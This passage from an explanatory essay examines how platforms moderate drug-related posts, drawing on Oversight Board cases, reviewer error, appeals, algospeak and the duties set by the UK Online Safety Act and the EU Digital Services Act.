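Account history is useful when an account posts little except offers, but it also carries forward past moderation mistakes. In the Adderall case, Meta's wrongful removal added a strike (penalty point) to earlier ones, and together they led to a 30-day restriction. Reading old messages also intrudes on privacy. Ofcom's *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* (2026) suggests that moderators read enough of the preceding messages to understand a suspected drug offer, but no more.

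A word list works better for choosing posts to review than for removing them. Ofcom publishes a list of drug slang, which includes "pot", but warns that it is incomplete and should be "used with caution" because slang changes. Ofcom also refers platforms to a separate National Crime Agency list, if they have access to it. It notes that sellers often replace street names with emoji.

A list could also reduce the cost of running a slow but accurate language model. Instead of running the model on all 100,000 posts, the site could run it on the 10,000 that contain "pot", which would include every drug offer that uses the word. The site would still need to check a random sample of the remaining posts for coded words missing from the list.

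Old words should come off the list when people stop using them as codes, but a small sample can be misleading. If 3 per cent of the posts with a word are drug offers, the chance that a random sample of 50 contains none is

0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22.

A site that dropped any word with no hits in a single sample of 50 would therefore lose about a fifth of words as useful as this one.

### What can go wrong in human review?

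In June 2021, a person with ADHD asked a private Facebook group how to talk to a doctor about Adderall without appearing to seek drugs. Meta's classifier rated the post unlikely to break any rule, and no user reported it. Almost two months later, Meta included the post in a random sample for training the classifier. A human reviewer labelled it a violation, and Meta removed it.

The writer appealed, but Meta upheld the removal after another human review. It admitted the error only when the Oversight Board took up the case, by which time the 30-day restriction had expired. The software had assessed the post correctly, but the reviewers' mistaken label was intended for training and could have taught the classifier the same error. Meta corrected the label in the classifier when it restored the post.

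Meta's *Prescription Drugs in Pregnancy and Childbirth* (2026) describes a similar case from the same year, this time starting when software flagged an Instagram video about the side effects of medicines for nausea in pregnancy. The woman who made the video also mentioned receiving fentanyl in a clinical setting during labour. After a human review, Meta removed the video for admitting to the use of a high-risk drug, and a second human review upheld the removal. Meta later accepted that its rules allow people to discuss their use of prescription drugs, though it shows such posts only to adults and doesn't recommend them.

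A second review helps most when the reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless posts. If their errors are independent, both will flag only 1 per cent, but if an unclear rule misleads them in the same way, the figure stays at 10 per cent. The Board found Meta's drug categories unclear to users in the Adderall case and asked the company to publish its internal definitions.

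The Board also asked Meta to assess regularly how accurately reviewers apply its rule on restricted goods. According to the Oversight Board's *Medicine-Related News in Malaysia* (2026), Meta replied that it already collects data on removals and restorations. The Board objected that these numbers don't measure accuracy. If a platform wrongly removed 100 posts, 20 of the writers appealed, and it restored 15 posts, its restoration figures would show 15 mistakes and miss the other 85. To measure accuracy, the platform would have to recheck a random sample of decisions, including those nobody appealed.

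The Malaysian case involved pictures, which can be as ambiguous as words. A Chinese-language newspaper posted six news items on Facebook, several with an image of unidentified pills beside a headline about drug prices or insurance. Meta removed all six and took down the newspaper's page, then reversed these decisions after the Board selected the case.

Appeals work badly if the person can't explain what happened. In *Instagram thinks I'm doing meth*, Jo Elvin (2026) recounts that Instagram restricted her account for promoting drug use and made her appeal before she could see the post it had flagged. The form let her say that she hadn't known the rule, that she believed in free speech, or that such promotion was acceptable in her region, but it had no option for denying that she had promoted drugs. The post turned out to be a 2017 joke about crystal meth and her blocked sinuses, and Instagram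 lifted the restriction about four hours after she appealed.

The order in which a platform handles appeals also matters. In the Adderall case, Meta told the Board that it handled appeals in the order they arrived. The Board suggested that Meta consider giving priority to people whose accounts it had restricted, since a late correction is of little use to them. Meta has since reported progress on ranking posts for human review, but the factors it names are severity, popularity and the likelihood of a violation, not whether the user's account is restricted.

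### The cost to lawful speech

Stricter filtering can affect people who have no reason to hide anything. In early 2025, a reproductive health research centre at Emory University posted on Instagram about mifepristone, a drug used in medical abortions. According to Fortune (2025), Instagram suspended the centre's account in March, rejected an appeal and deleted the account. The centre got it back after reaching someone at Meta, then learned it had been flagged for trying to "buy, sell, promote or exchange illegal or restricted drugs".

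The Oversight Board's *Educational posts about ovulation* (2023) concerns two sex education posts that Meta removed under a different rule, its policy on nudity and sexual activity. Meta restored both after the Board brought the appeals to its attention.

It is harder to say how common such mistakes are. Pinsof and York (2026), in *Prescription Drugs in Pregnancy and Childbirth*, call wrongful enforcement against reproductive health posts on Meta's platforms "rampant". They work for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that campaigns on the issue. Their evidence includes confirmed removals, but a collection of cases doesn't give an error rate.

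In a public comment on the Oversight Board's page *Prescription drugs in pregnancy and childbirth* (2026), the campaign group CensHERship reports that 95 per cent of the women's health organisations and individuals it surveyed had experienced removals or restrictions. The problem is therefore familiar to many people in the field, but the figure does not measure the share of posts that platforms remove. A respondent with only one removed post counts towards the 95 per cent, and people who have lost posts are probably more likely to answer such a survey.

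A restriction can also cost money. Elvin says that her Instagram Stories used to get at least 10,000 views but fell to about 800, and that she had to report the low figures to a paying advertiser. The restriction may not explain the whole drop, since it dated from 30 July and she noticed the fall only in November. None of these cases involves a licensed gun dealer or a sex worker, so they are weak evidence of how stricter filters would affect those groups.

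There are also good reasons for strictness. Meta told the Board in the Adderall case that it cannot assess a writer's intent, and that dealers and people with addictions may join medical groups to get around enforcement. If a platform exempted every post in a patient group, sellers could use those groups to avoid removal. Reviewing suspicious posts there before removing them would take staff time but make wrongful removals less likely.

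Fear of removal changes how people write about lawful subjects. Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023), in *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, interviewed users who expected penalties for harmless posts on subjects TikTok seemed not to want. These users turned to algospeak to avoid the penalties, but it often made it harder for them to produce good content. The interviews show what users expected, but not whether TikTok would have penalised the plain words.

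The anthropologist Kendra Calhoun calls this practice "linguistic self-censorship" in an interview for *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (Yates, 2024). News organisations do it too. In *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*, Erika Marzano of the German broadcaster DW says that TikTok sometimes flags DW's videos about drug policy almost immediately. Her team alters words with symbols, numbers and asterisks, but avoids euphemisms because they can be specific to one language or group.

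That choice is probably sensible for readers. In the experiment by Fillies and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini struggled with code words but still worked out most words when the researchers changed only their spelling or sound, even at the highest level of alteration.

Self-censorship also makes moderation harder, because it leads people to use the same codes in harmless posts. Suppose that a coded word appears in 400 posts, and 300 of them (75 per cent) offer drugs. The site then starts removing posts with plain drug names, so people who write about addiction or drug policy switch to the coded word and add 600 posts. Now only 30 per cent of the 1,000 posts with the word offer drugs.

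### Advertising, selling and discussing

Three more Board decisions show why a drug's name is not enough to decide a case. The Oversight Board's *Ayahuasca brew* (2022) concerns an Instagram post that discussed a psychoactive drink, mainly in a religious context. Meta removed the post, arguing that a ban on positive comments about the drink protected public health. The Board ordered Meta to restore it because the post didn't explain how to use the drink or where to get it. The Board also recommended that Meta allow positive discussion of traditional and religious drug use.

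The Oversight Board's *Sri Lanka pharmaceuticals* (2023) upheld Meta's decision to leave up a post that openly asked for donated medicines during Sri Lanka's financial crisis. A classifier that looks only for requests for drugs would have trouble distinguishing this appeal from an attempt to get pills without a prescription.

The Oversight Board's *Promoting ketamine for non FDA approved treatments* (2024) reached the opposite conclusion. An Instagram user had described taking ketamine for anxiety and depression, and Meta left the post up. The Board decided the post should come down because it broke both the restricted goods rule and Meta's rules for posts that a business pays someone to make. A similar account from an unpaid patient could have been acceptable, and the text may not show whether the user was paid.

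The Board also wanted Meta to explain what counts as a "supervised medical setting", since some companies mail ketamine to people's homes. Gizmodo reported that Meta rejected the Board's advice and that the Board stood by it. Neither software nor reviewers can apply a distinction that the rule leaves unclear.

### What does the law require?

British law mainly targets supply. The Online Safety Act lists offering to supply a controlled drug among its priority offences, and platforms must assess the risk of such content and swiftly take it down once they know about it. According to Ofcom, to judge content illegal, a platform needs reasonable grounds to infer that the conduct and state of mind required for an offence are present, and no reasonable grounds to infer a defence. This is a lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

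The table compares this with Meta's own rules for some common kinds of post.

| Post | UK law, according to Ofcom | Meta's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Offers a controlled drug for sale | Illegal | Banned |
| Shows or admits taking an illegal drug | Not illegal in itself | Usually banned, with an exception for recovery |
| Describes taking a prescribed medicine | Not illegal in itself | Allowed, but only adults can see it |
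| Reports news about medicine prices | Not illegal in itself | Allowed |

An illegal offer is still illegal when it's worded in code. Ofcom tells platforms to consider slang and emoji, and says that "offer" has its ordinary meaning, so a post can be an offer without stating a price. A site that flagged "pot" only when a price appeared would miss some illegal offers. Jokes and film clips don't count as offers, so Elvin's post would have been protected.

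Ofcom asks for stronger evidence for drug equipment because people also use pipes and bongs for tobacco. A platform will probably need explicit words or strong clues in the context before it can infer an illegal purpose. However, a link or QR code with no text can amount to encouraging an offence if the context makes the intention clear.

Guns require further judgements. Showing a gun is illegal only if a business displays it for sale without authorisation, and a link to an encrypted messaging app can be part of such a display. Ofcom accepts that platforms will struggle to tell whether a seller is a registered dealer. Platforms can assume that a British seller on social media is not authorised to sell most handguns, which fall into a specially restricted class. They can't assume this for shotguns, so a platform that removes every post offering a shotgun will probably remove some lawful ones.

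A platform may ban more than the law does. Many sites, for example, prohibit lawful sexual content, and Ofcom has no power to make them carry it. A site that properly enforces rules broader than the criminal law also meets its takedown duty without judging whether each post is illegal. This makes broad bans attractive, but the Act requires platforms to have regard to freedom of expression, and Ofcom encourages them to consider how their rules affect it.

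The European Union's Digital Services Act takes its definition of illegal content from EU law and the laws of member states, so the same cannabis offer can be treated differently from one country to another. The Act has no list of coded words, and it rules out any general obligation on platforms to monitor everything their users post. It requires platforms to give reasons when they remove a post, such as one about a soup pot that software mistook for a drug offer. Except on small platforms, users can also complain through an internal system, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions instead of leaving them entirely to software.
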